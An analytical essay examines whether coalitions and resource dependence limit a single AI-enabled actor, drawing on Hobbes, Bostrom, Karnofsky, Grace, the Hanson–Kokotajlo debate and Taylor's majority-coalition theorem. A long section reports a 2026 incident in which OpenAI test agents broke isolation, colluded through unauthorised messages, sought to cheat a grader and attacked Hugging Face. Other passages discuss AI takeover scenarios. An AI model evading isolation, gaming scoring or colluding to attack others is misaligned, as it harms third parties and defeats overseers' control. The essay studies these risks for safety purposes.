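# Coalitions, natural resources and the limits on the power of a single AI-enabled actor

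## The argument that no single agent can overpower everyone else

The argument is that no single ruler, company or machine, however strong or clever, can overpower everyone else, because the others can combine against it and it needs resources that they hold. The idea is much older than artificial intelligence (AI). In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), his treatise on the state, Thomas Hobbes observed that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or "by confederacy with others" who share his danger.

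Hobbes took no comfort from this. Men who are roughly equal in ability are equal in hope, he reasoned. Two who want the same thing become enemies, each tries to strike before the other does, and the result is a war of every man against every man, which lasts until some common power keeps them all in awe. His remark also rests on a premise that nobody can carry over to AI without further argument, namely that men differ very little in body and mind. An AI system might outthink every person by a wide margin. And secret plotting works against a man partly because he has one body, whereas software can run in many copies. The modern argument therefore leaves equality and assassination aside and turns on what each side holds. It has four premises:

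1. Power rests on resources and on other people's cooperation, not on cleverness alone.
2. The others together hold more of both than the single actor does.
3. The others will notice the threat and act together in time.
4. The single actor cannot replace what they withhold.

If all four are true, the actor's power is limited, however clever the actor is. But an actor could still grow very rich or do a great deal of damage while staying well short of that limit.

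### Single actors, coalitions and dominance

A single actor is a decision-making unit with one set of aims, such as an autonomous AI system and its copies, a small group, a firm or a state. A coalition is several actors with separate aims who pool effort or resources for a shared purpose, here to constrain the single actor.

The argument usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do, though definitions vary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, uses the term for systems that can automate most human tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs at the level of the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than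 AGI. Both need compute, the processing power of the chips that developers use to train and run them.

Treating an AI system and its copies as one actor is a reasonable convention. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), groups of AGIs could coordinate closely, and in the extreme case they might be copies of a single base agent that communicate at very high bandwidth. Whether the copies would keep the same aims is a separate question.

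People who command an AGI are a different kind of actor from an AGI that has escaped human control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that such people would hold an unparalleled concentration of power, which they could use to take control covertly or to manipulate a population into accepting them as leaders. States fit the definition of a single agent least well. In a speculative essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that American companies would compete to sell new technology abroad even where the sales eroded their country's lead. The United States would act as a single agent in this respect only if its government made a large effort, or if a small group had seized the government and ran it with obedient AI.

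The outcome at issue is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough to bring an actor "complete world domination" (as quoted by Forethought). How large a lead is enough depends on the circumstances. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an EA Forum reference entry, notes that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to threaten destruction, because it may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones.

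The atomic bomb shows that the power a technological advantage gives depends on who holds it. In an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by dropping its few early bombs on Soviet cities and building more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace found the scenario plausible but noted that the United States was already a large fraction of the world. A small group inside the bomb project would have struggled to do the same with those bombs.

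The older term "singleton" describes the state of affairs that might follow a decisive strategic advantage. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a single moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself would qualify. A coalition could therefore become a singleton if its members permanently merged their decision-making. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, and cited the long rise from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states. That forecast is compatible with the four premises, because they concern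 an actor that seeks control against the will of everyone else.

### Grounds and doubts

Hobbes again offers a starting point for premise 1, that power takes more than cleverness. In chapter 10 he defined a man's power as his present means to obtain some future good, and divided it into two kinds. Natural power is excellence of body or mind, such as strength, prudence or eloquence. Instrumental power consists of things like riches, reputation and friends, which people acquire through their natural powers or through luck and then use to acquire more. On this scheme intelligence is one power among several, which is a weaker claim than that intelligence is not power. But the scheme also allows a way around the premise, since an actor that starts with only cleverness can use it to acquire the rest.

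Many who fear an AI takeover accept premise 1, at least tacitly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the usual reasoning, which they trace to Bostrom among others, that AGI would have an incentive to accumulate power and resources because these help with almost any final goal. An agent that could get everything it wanted by thinking alone would have no such incentive. The dispute is mostly about how quickly an AI could use its intelligence to gain resources, and how much resistance it would have to overcome.

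Premise 2 is that the others hold more. The reading group considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in Grace's discussion that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that a project might need to outweigh only a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere.

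Christiano himself noted that the importance of different resources can change. If AI research capacity abruptly went from a small share of the world's wealth to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% without taking anything from anyone. He thought this was not too likely, and even less likely if people saw the change coming. Still, today's distribution of resources supports premise 2 only to the extent that today's valuations last.

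Whether everyone else outweighs one actor also depends on who is allied with whom. By Forethought's figures, the United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world outproduces it. Together with its allies, however, it produces more than half. No fixed margin makes a coalition safe. Hobbes argued in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* that the number of people needed for security depends on the enemy they fear, and that they have enough when the enemy's advantage is too small to decide a war, and so too small to tempt him into starting one.

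In the same chapter he gave the main reason to doubt premise 3, that the others will act together in time. Even a large group cannot expect its numbers to protect it if each member acts on his own wants and beliefs. With AI, the threat may also be hard to notice. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, cannot easily be counted, and that policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They also think that a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently improving at explosive speed. On their account, whether others act in time depends largely on whether the danger is visible, because governments that could see it might be willing to run very large risks to stop it.

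How much time is enough is disputed. In his July 2025 critique of *AI 2027* (a scenario in which misaligned AI systems defeat humanity), the programmer Vitalik Buterin argued that if the world's strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors and filters against a biological attack. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, agreed in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that a rival, friendly AI could prepare such defences quickly enough against any particular attack. However, he expected power to have concentrated too far by then, and feared that defenders six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the exchange, answered that physical infrastructure and a takeover would also take years to roll out, so a six-month delay seemed tolerable. Both sides relied on judgement rather than measurements,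 and they disagree about whether the pace of research or the pace of construction sets the deadline.

The others may also hinder an actor without any agreement among themselves. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that an agent which optimises unilaterally among other adaptive agents undermines itself. Its training reflects how the others behaved before it arrived. Once it acts, they change their behaviour, so what it learned no longer predicts what they will do. This gives some reason to expect the others to hinder an actor even where premise 3 is false, but it does not show that they would stop one with overwhelming force.

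Premise 4 concerns whether a country could replace what others supply. No country can now make every essential kind of output. Forethought gives the example of computer chips. An America cut off from trade would have to rediscover the progress of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, before it could produce more of them. The essay treats this as a severe short-term setback but not a permanent barrier. According to the summary by Amadori and colleagues, those who expect AI to deliver dominance argue that if a shortage of compute or energy held up AI research, AI might ease the shortage itself, for instance by speeding up the design and production of more efficient chips.

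That claim belongs to a position Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, the main rival to the argument from coalitions and resources. According to the doctrine, once AI systems do most AI research, each advance speeds up the next and any gap between the leader and the rest widens. The leader uses its lead to develop new weapons and defences, including cyberattacks that disable retaliation and missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence. It can then neutralise its opponents with little effort and forbid all other AI programmes. Followers of the doctrine can accept that the others hold more resources at the start (premise 2), but they deny that the others will have time to use them or that the leader will keep needing what the others have.

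### The coalition part and the resource part

Premises 2 and 3 form the coalition part of the argument, which is that the others are stronger together and do unite. Premises 1 and 4 form the resource part, which is that power requires inputs and the actor cannot make up for the ones it lacks. Either part could be true without the other.

Hobbes describes a man who plants, sows, builds and occupies a good piece of land. Even if he needs nothing from his neighbours, a coalition of them can limit him, because they can come "with forces united" and take his harvest, his liberty or his life.

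*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers the reverse case, in which a superintelligence is misaligned, acquisitive and too strong for any coalition of humans to punish or defeat, but wants what people produce. People can make predation unprofitable by threatening to produce only enough for their own subsistence. Even if they cannot escape, a sufficiently patient superintelligence takes only some of their output, because taking more now would make them less productive and leave less to take later. The resource limit therefore operates here without a coalition able to enforce anything. It still depends on the superintelligence valuing human output, which relates to premise 4, and the threat would lose its force if machines could supply the same goods.

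In practice, the parts of the argument often depend on each other. If several suppliers each have the input the actor lacks, they must all agree to withhold it, and that agreement can collapse just as an agreement to fight can. A sole supplier can refuse without anyone else's agreement, and a natural shortage limits the actor even if nobody refuses to supply it.

### Preventing dominance, raising its cost, reversing it

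A coalition can constrain a single actor in three ways. It can prevent dominance, so that the actor never gains a decisive strategic advantage. It can make dominance less worthwhile, so that the actor gains less from it or decides not to try. Or it can reverse dominance by ending the control of an actor that has already won.

Bostrom wrote in his note on singletons that if people come to think a singleton's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, their resistance may reduce the chance that one forms. Creating one by force would be costly and risky if opponents have significant powers, though he added that trying to stop one can be costly and risky too. He was less hopeful about reversing a singleton once it had formed, because it might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it block every internal challenge.

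The same act can fall under more than one of these headings, depending on what the actor has won. In Grace's discussion, Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its productive assets confiscated by force than to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. Confiscation would both reverse the firm's economic dominance and prevent it from dominating the world.

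The deadline implied by "in time" in premise 3 therefore depends on the aim. Prevention has to succeed before the actor gains its advantage. Efforts to make domination less worthwhile can begin earlier and continue afterwards, as when people cut their output under a superintelligence they cannot punish. Reversal comes later still, when people must organise under an actor that already has the upper hand. It is impossible against a true singleton, which by definition can prevent any threat to its supremacy, so a coalition could reverse an actor's dominance only before the actor has secured it.

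## One clever agent or a population of copies

Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) that intelligence helps, but humans are powerful mainly because they share their modest discoveries and accumulate them over generations. Writers on AI risk often argue instead that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent, so something more intelligent still would dominate humans. If Grace is right, premise 1 holds and cleverness alone brings little power.

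She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American of the 21st century. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from across the oceans. Much of Bob's power came from intelligence, but mostly that of Alice and the people who lived between them. Bob also benefits from better coordination through banks, global trade and the internet, while Alice can hope for at most an occasional meeting of several tribes. Once everyone shares the same inheritance, being clever adds surprisingly little, since geniuses today live much as other people do.

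Grace's other example is the Manhattan Project, in which about 100,000 people took several years to build the first atomic bombs. It took that long even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann, whose cleverness was legendary. Grace allows that the project might have taken twice as much labour without certain individuals, though she suspects that these people were managers more than scientists. Anyone who expects an AI somewhat smarter than a person to invent even better weapons by itself is comparing one mind with a whole society's effort, and is wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

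Grace mentions mathematics as an exception to this pattern, since the hardest problem that humanity can solve is roughly the hardest that its best mathematician can solve. An AI that slightly surpasses that person therefore surpasses everyone at once. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic and has a commercial interest in such claims, reports in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI models are beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. Building weapons or governing a territory looks much more like the Manhattan Project than like proving a theorem, but a few steps in a bid for power, such as finding a flaw in widely used software, may depend on a single insight.

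What a person can do with society's inheritance also depends on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or make them president. Humans may choose not to give AI systems such opportunities. If an AI has no legal rights or wages, and its owners sell its work and keep the money, its discoveries mostly enrich them and their customers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. A system can become much more capable without gaining much power.

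Grace looks for evidence that intelligence overwhelms other advantages and finds little. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elephants, though more intelligent than gnats, do not rule them. These comparisons are not very strong, because elephants have no use for power over gnats, and people with high IQs live among others who are nearly as clever and under laws that stop anyone from seizing power. Still, the earnings figures suggest that, within the human range, intelligence is one advantage among several.

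Grace accepts an awkward consequence of her argument, which is that if shared knowledge and coordination made humans powerful, they could make AI systems powerful too. Her best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at drawing on humanity's stock of information and at coordinating, although they may miss things that people learn only by living and working together. So it matters how much thinking AI systems do in total. She thinks they probably could not take over the world if all of them together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations.

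### How many copies could run

A developer needs far more compute to train an AI system than to run one copy of it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post of 2022 on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used this difference to estimate how many copies the developer of the first human-level system could run. He took his figures from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that the system would arrive around 2036 and could do anything that a person working remotely from a computer could do. The calculation has four steps:

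1. Training the system takes about 10³⁰ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.
2. Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years.
4. The compute that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each.

Karnofsky put the world's working-age population at about 5 billion (65% of 7.9 billion), so the copies would amount to about 6% of it. He gave the range as 5 to 10%. There would be more than 100 times as many copies as active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and more than 1,000 times as many as staff at Google.

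The estimated population depends entirely on the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run each copy, and both figures were guesses about a machine that did not exist. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy was a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure and leaving training compute unchanged reduces the population to 30 million, or 0.6% of people of working age. Karnofsky pointed out that her central assumptions as a whole would give a larger population than his. That is possible only because they also include a training run that uses much more compute. The one-year period is also arbitrary. If the developer's chips had completed the training in three months, they could run about 1.2 billion copies at a time.

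He treated 300 million as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, so there might soon be billions of them. How far their number could grow depends on electricity and chips.

The figures from 2026 are partly forecasts as well. Amodei expects the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances of it, a number he says matches the projected size of computing clusters in about 2027. Each instance would absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million instances at these speeds would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, and three million at the top speed would match Karnofsky's 300 million. Amodei calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a thought experiment, he asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser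 of a major state when 50 million people, far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world.

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran tests with tens of thousands of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) working in parallel. This is the largest group in this debate that anyone has observed, and it is about 10,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's population. The number comes from outside researchers who investigated what some of those agents did next. It covers only one set of tests at one company, so many more instances must have been running worldwide.

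A workforce this large would answer part of Grace's objection. The Manhattan Project needed only 100,000 people, and 300 million remote workers are comparable to a society, provided they work together. But Grace also points out that much of the new thinking may not pursue any goal of the AI's own. Most copies might write software or answer customers' questions, and only the effort they put into gaining power would count towards a takeover. A very large workforce can also run out of useful desk work. Clinical trials take time however many people analyse the results, and somebody has to build a factory before it can produce anything.

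### Would they combine or compete?

Section 1 counts an AI system and its copies as a single actor, on the assumption that they share one set of aims. Karnofsky makes a broader assumption. He asks readers to suppose that, for some strange reason, humans keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then asks who would win. People often object that many companies and governments will have AI, so a balance of power will protect everyone. He considers this a reasonable reply to many horror stories about new technology. But he thinks a balance of power between the AIs' owners is no help if the AIs as a group have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against them, because what matters then is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. This conclusion follows from his assumption and is not evidence for it.

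The economist Robin Hanson doubts that assumption. He can believe that AI systems will become powerful, but not that they will naturally form a coalition against humans. He expects different organisations to build them for different purposes and put each one to work for a particular owner. Powerful people could already stage coups against one another but mostly do not, so Hanson wants a special reason to expect coups from AIs.

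Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expects AIs with different designs, owners and goals to strike bargains with each other at human expense. He compares them to the European powers, which fought each other constantly and still managed to divide much of the world between them. A local ruler who relied on their rivalry for protection would have made a disastrous mistake. Kokotajlo expects such bargains even if AIs are no better than people at coordinating, and he thinks they will be better. Humans are far from the best possible coordinators, and AIs may have methods that humans lack, such as reading each other's source code to check that a promise is sincere.

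He also compared humans facing AI to horses, which could once have united against people but never did. Hanson replied that horses are terrible at coordinating, and that they did not build humans or put them to work. Kokotajlo answered with a story about Atlantis, an island whose people hire more and more Europeans but forbid themselves to learn European languages or ideas. After three centuries, Europeans outnumber the islanders by 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy. Although the Europeans came as servants on the islanders' terms, nobody would expect the islanders to stay in charge.

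The story is persuasive largely because of the ban on learning, which Kokotajlo included to represent humans who cannot keep up with AI research however hard they try. If the islanders could understand what the newcomers were doing, or hire some of them to explain it, they would be in a much better position. So the disagreement is partly about whether humans can use some AIs to monitor others.

Kokotajlo also considers what would happen if all the AIs but one joined with humans to defeat the remaining AI. The winners would then have to decide whom to exclude next. He argues that as AIs grow stronger relative to people, humans become a burden to their allies and are likely to be the ones excluded. Theorems on majority coalitions can help to test this claim about the stability of coalitions.

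Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, disputes the timing. He argues that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees and that current AI systems cannot merge into a single agent. If the ability improves gradually, control will become concentrated gradually too, so people will see harm before it becomes extreme and be able to pull back. He also expects humans to hand over control when AIs are only modestly better than people at coordinating. Until then, AIs with separate aims would have the same reasons as everyone else to settle their differences by law and trade, since they would usually lose less that way than by fighting.

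One objection is that gradual improvement can still end with AIs that act as one. Barnett can accept this, since he claims that there will be time to respond. The argument then depends again on premise 3, because warnings are useful only if the others act on them, and a company that profits from agents working well together has a reason to keep improving that ability.

Amodei gives a more specific reason to doubt that AIs would check one another. Humans vary enormously, but AI companies train and control their systems with broadly the same techniques, which may fail in the same way everywhere. Training is also so expensive that nearly all systems might derive from a handful of base models. Still, he does not conclude that a revolt is likely. In his experience, AI models have a wide range of human-like motives rather than one narrow goal, and he rejects the view that theory alone shows that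 dangerous aims are inevitable or even probable.

Copies of the same agent do not necessarily share interests. They share a goal if they all want the world to be the same way, but they may compete if each wants to complete its own task, just as two identical shopkeepers would compete for customers. The tests at OpenAI in July 2026 gave each agent its own task.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The tests consisted of cybersecurity problems, and OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of them found a way to communicate, and a large group went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI let in three outside investigators. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third from another research organisation, Redwood Research. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent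 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, contains these counts:

| | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Agents that OpenAI launched | tens of thousands |
| Agents that joined the unauthorised exchange of messages | 1,200 |
| Messages and files they sent, 8 to 13 July | more than 70,000 |
| Agents that took part in the attack | 700 |

About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

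Seven hundred agents is at most a few per cent of all those that OpenAI launched, but most of the others seem never to have come across the messages, so they could not join or refuse. Among the agents that were in contact while the attack was under way, more than 90% took part. The share taking part was about 20% at first and rose quickly once one agent had shown that the attack could work.

The agents divided up the work. One of them sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things no single agent could have. This fits Grace's account of where power comes from. The agents also understood each other's very brief messages with surprising ease, perhaps because they were the same or similar models working on similar problems.

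The agents also shared a mistaken belief that an automated scorer would check how each of them had obtained its answer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented any such check. Within hours the group had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the problems, but because of this belief the agents did not simply submit them. They spent days looking for ways to fool the check, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn more about it. Among a thousand independent experts, someone would probably have tested the assumption, but copies that read the same document may all misread it in the same way.

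Although each agent had its own task, many had a common interest in cooperating, because their tasks were impossible and a general method of cheating would have helped them all. Some also risked failing their own task by running experiments to gain information for the group. Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. She writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents instead did not free-ride and were often eager to help even when they gained nothing by it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Hall, who studies the political economy of superintelligence at Anthropic, was also struck by the priority that agents gave to collective efforts. If this behaviour is typical, groups of AI agents may avoid one of the main weaknesses of human coalitions, whose members are tempted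 to leave the work to others.

There are several reasons to be careful with that conclusion. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and the agents may have treated other agents' requests as instructions. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose records it read and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The message count depends much less on the model's judgements than the accounts of self-sacrifice do. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the week or so around the attack, although the agents' intrusions had gone on for two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

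A commenter on Cotra's post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. This would explain the alliance between agents with impossible tasks, but it less easily explains why other agents put their own success at risk.

The incident shows that more than a thousand copies can form a working organisation within days, even though nobody designed it and their developer had tried to keep them apart. This weakens any argument that relies on AI systems being poor at coordinating. On Barnett's own view, coordination should improve gradually, and by July 2026 it was already good enough for an attack on a real company.

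The incident does much less to settle the dispute between Hanson and Kokotajlo. All the agents came from one company, faced the same kind of test and had not been given opposing goals. They were trying to get a passing score, not power over people. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have also set up unauthorised message boards, but that is different from agents of rival companies joining forces. Cotra feels that, measured from the cheating AI models did six months earlier, the incident is more than halfway to a full AI takeover, because another jump of this size could lead agents to establish a hidden presence inside an AI company and expand it. She is judging a trend largely from one very large case.

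The way the episode ended supports premise 1. The agents had organised themselves well, but they were running on other people's computers. Early on 12 July a large fraction of them stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and the next day Hugging Face shut out the rest.

Researchers do not yet know why the agents cooperated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to establish whether instances of a model colluded and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Kokotajlo concedes that developers could train AIs to be bad at coordinating, for instance by rewarding them for betraying one another, but he does not expect developers to do this by default. His remedy looks practical if the agents cooperated because of training that OpenAI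 could change, but if cooperation comes with general competence, it would be harder to remove without making the agents less useful.

### The coalition's own AI

The coalition would have AI too. Grace argues that an advanced AI should be compared with humans who have the best available tools, including other AI systems. An AI agent making art in 2022 would have worked much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist in 2022 who used an image generator. If people keep getting tools that match each new AI ability, an AI agent might never have an overwhelming lead over them in important tasks.

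Grace still sees some advantages for the agent. A suitable tool may not exist, for instance if developers cannot train such a capable system without producing an agent. An agent can also fit every step to its final goal, while a tool has information only about its own part of the job. And using one's own ability is smoother than using a tool. Someone who can multiply in their head, for example, never has to look for a calculator. Grace thinks this last advantage matters mostly in brief, unimportant tasks. In a large financial decision, the effort of fetching a calculator is negligible. By the same reasoning, humans with tools should do relatively well in long scientific projects and badly in fast-moving conflicts. The attack on Hugging Face was a fast-moving conflict, since the share of agents taking part rose from a fifth to nearly all within hours.

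The investigation afterwards is a good example of humans with tools. Wijk and colleagues say they could not have done it in the time available without AI, but they had to trust GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. It also made errors that they overlooked for some time. A coalition's tools may therefore fail when it needs them against similar systems, which is a practical case of Amodei's worry about shared training.

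A coalition also needs access to good models. It could rent them from the leading companies, but a company that the coalition wants to constrain can refuse. Open-weight models are safer because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and nobody can take it back. However, the open-weight models available to a coalition may lag behind the leader's best. If a takeover would take years, as Davidson argued in the exchange over *AI 2027*, a coalition could get by with models that are six months behind. On Kokotajlo's view, it could not, unless it had another advantage to make up for the lag.

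More compute could be that advantage. By Karnofsky's arithmetic, the number of copies grows in proportion to the hardware, so a coalition with ten times the leader's chips could run ten times as many copies of a model that needs the same compute per copy. Whether this makes up for a weaker model depends on the task. Extra copies can search many computer systems for known flaws, but they help little with a problem that none of them can solve, as Grace's example from mathematics shows.

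The difficulty becomes more serious with superintelligence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible, though not certain, that only other superintelligent agents could keep a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. In that case, the defending agents could take over themselves if they all chose to combine.

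## What a majority coalition can guarantee

Premise 2 is that the other actors together hold more than the single actor. This protects them only if starting with a larger share lets them end with a larger share. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proved a theorem about when this holds in a simplified contest where everyone starts from an equal position and nobody can damage the prize.

### Copying the opponent

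In Taylor's game, n players compete for a prize. Each chooses an action, and the rules then divide the prize according to everyone's actions and some fact about the world that the players may not know. The game is unit-sum, meaning no share is negative and the shares add up to 1. It is also symmetric, meaning that if players swap actions, they also swap shares, so nobody has a privileged position. A coalition chooses a policy, which sets the probability of each combination of actions by its members. Actors of unequal size are represented as groups of equal players. For example, an AI system with 10% of the world's resources is a group of 10 players out of 100.

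Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1, can get at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, provided that it knows its opponents' policy. The proof has four steps:

1. Treat everyone outside the coalition as one rival group of m players. The rival has at most 1/k of all players, so the coalition is large enough to form k − 1 separate groups of m.
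2. Each of these groups copies the rival's policy and makes its random choices independently. Any remaining members of the coalition can do what they like.
3. There are now k groups of the same size with the same policy, counting the rival. Because the game is symmetric, they all expect the same share.
4. The shares add up to 1, so none of the k groups can expect more than 1/k. The rival therefore gets at most 1/k, and the coalition gets the rest.

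A coalition of 90 players out of 100 can form nine groups of 10, each copying the 10 rivals. All ten groups, including the rivals, then expect the same share, so the coalition can expect at least 90% of the prize. A coalition of 60 can form only one group of 40 to match the 40 rivals, with 20 players left over. The rivals can then expect up to half of the prize, so the theorem guarantees the coalition only the other half. The guarantee stays at half up to 66 players, then jumps to two-thirds at 67 and three-quarters at 75.

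Taylor's proof covers plans that depend on surprise, even though a large coalition is usually easier to spy on than a small one. The copying groups do not coordinate with each other, so each has to keep its plans secret only among as many players as the rival does. But each group must be able to coordinate its own members as effectively as the rival can. If the rival is a population of AI copies that can organise themselves within days, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, groups of people of the same size may be unable to copy it.

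A minority has no similar guarantee. Taylor shows this with a game in which each player picks a number, say from 1 to 100, and those who picked the most popular number share the prize. A majority coalition can choose a number at random and have all its members pick it. Each outsider then has a 1% chance of guessing the number, so the outsiders together can expect at most 1% of the prize, even if they are 49% of the players. An actor that starts with more than half of the resources may therefore end up with almost all of them. The same threshold matters in models of economic growth.

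### A majority that loses

A coalition with 60% of the players may get no more than the guaranteed half, even if it sees its opponents' moves before choosing its own. Suppose that five players each choose red or blue. Those who choose the more common colour pay $1 each, and the others divide the money equally. Two players form an alliance and choose different colours.

If the other three all choose blue, the pair's player on red collects $1 from each of the four players on blue. The pair gains $4 and loses $1, so the three lose $3 between them. Their best reply is to split, with two on blue and one on red. The three players on blue then pay $1 each, and the two on red share the $3 equally. The pair gains $1.50 and loses $1, so the three still lose 50 cents between them. Adding $1 to every player's result and dividing by five turns this into a unit-sum game, in which the three get exactly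 half of the prize. Larger majorities can do just as badly. In a version with 34 colours, 67 of the 101 players get only half of the prize against the other 34.

The game is unusual because it penalises popular choices, but a majority does not always lose. In a version with seven players and two colours, an alliance of four beats an alliance of three. The three players in the smaller game do badly because two of them can copy the opposing pair, but the third has no partner and loses $1 whichever colour he chooses.

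If the three share their losses, each is about 17 cents worse off. But two of them could instead play as a second pair. Each pair would then gain 50 cents, and the third player would lose a dollar. Taylor's theorem doesn't account for this temptation because it concerns only the coalition's total, not how the members divide it.

### Strategy-stealing and its exceptions

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) applies similar reasoning to AI. Suppose unaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with those of humans, control 1% of the world's resources and humans the other 99%. The assumption is that for any strategy the AIs could use to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of humans with similar resources could use a comparable one to gain comparable influence. Humans could then hope to keep about 99% of the influence over the long-term future.

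The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from a proof in game theory, which *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) sets out. The proof applies to symmetric games for two players in which an extra move is never a disadvantage. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. But the proof does not show how the first player should play. Christiano's assumption is more demanding, because humans would have to find the matching strategy and carry it out.

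Christiano discusses many ways the assumption could fail. An obvious one is that humans may not learn how to make AI systems that pursue human goals. Unaligned AIs would then be better at thinking, and humans could not copy this advantage because they would have no equally capable AI they could trust. People may also care less about the distant future than the AIs do, and so spend resources that the AIs would save. In the discussion of his post, Christiano added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

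Wei Dai, who took part in that discussion, thought there was a deeper problem. An AI that defers to its user may also defer to the user's mistakes, such as rejecting a strategy too subtle for a person to understand. Christiano replied that users need not understand every move, because they can ask their AI to gain influence that they can later use for whatever they want, and to keep them in control of it. This answers Dai only if the AI can correctly judge what counts as staying in control in situations that users cannot follow.

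Even with trustworthy AI, real conflicts differ from Taylor's game in three important ways, one of which is that real actors have unequal positions. A country without a coast cannot copy a naval strategy, and an AI can threaten to release a deadly virus while humans have no equivalent threat against software. Taylor suggests that a coalition should copy the rival's general method of turning its circumstances into resources, but she admits that it is not obvious how to work out this method from what the rival does.

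The coalition also has to know its rival's policy, but an AI with 1% of the world's resources would have good reason to hide. Humans with the other 99% would gain little from hiding too. Their natural response would be to destroy the AI with overwhelming force, which they could do only if they knew that it existed and where it was running.

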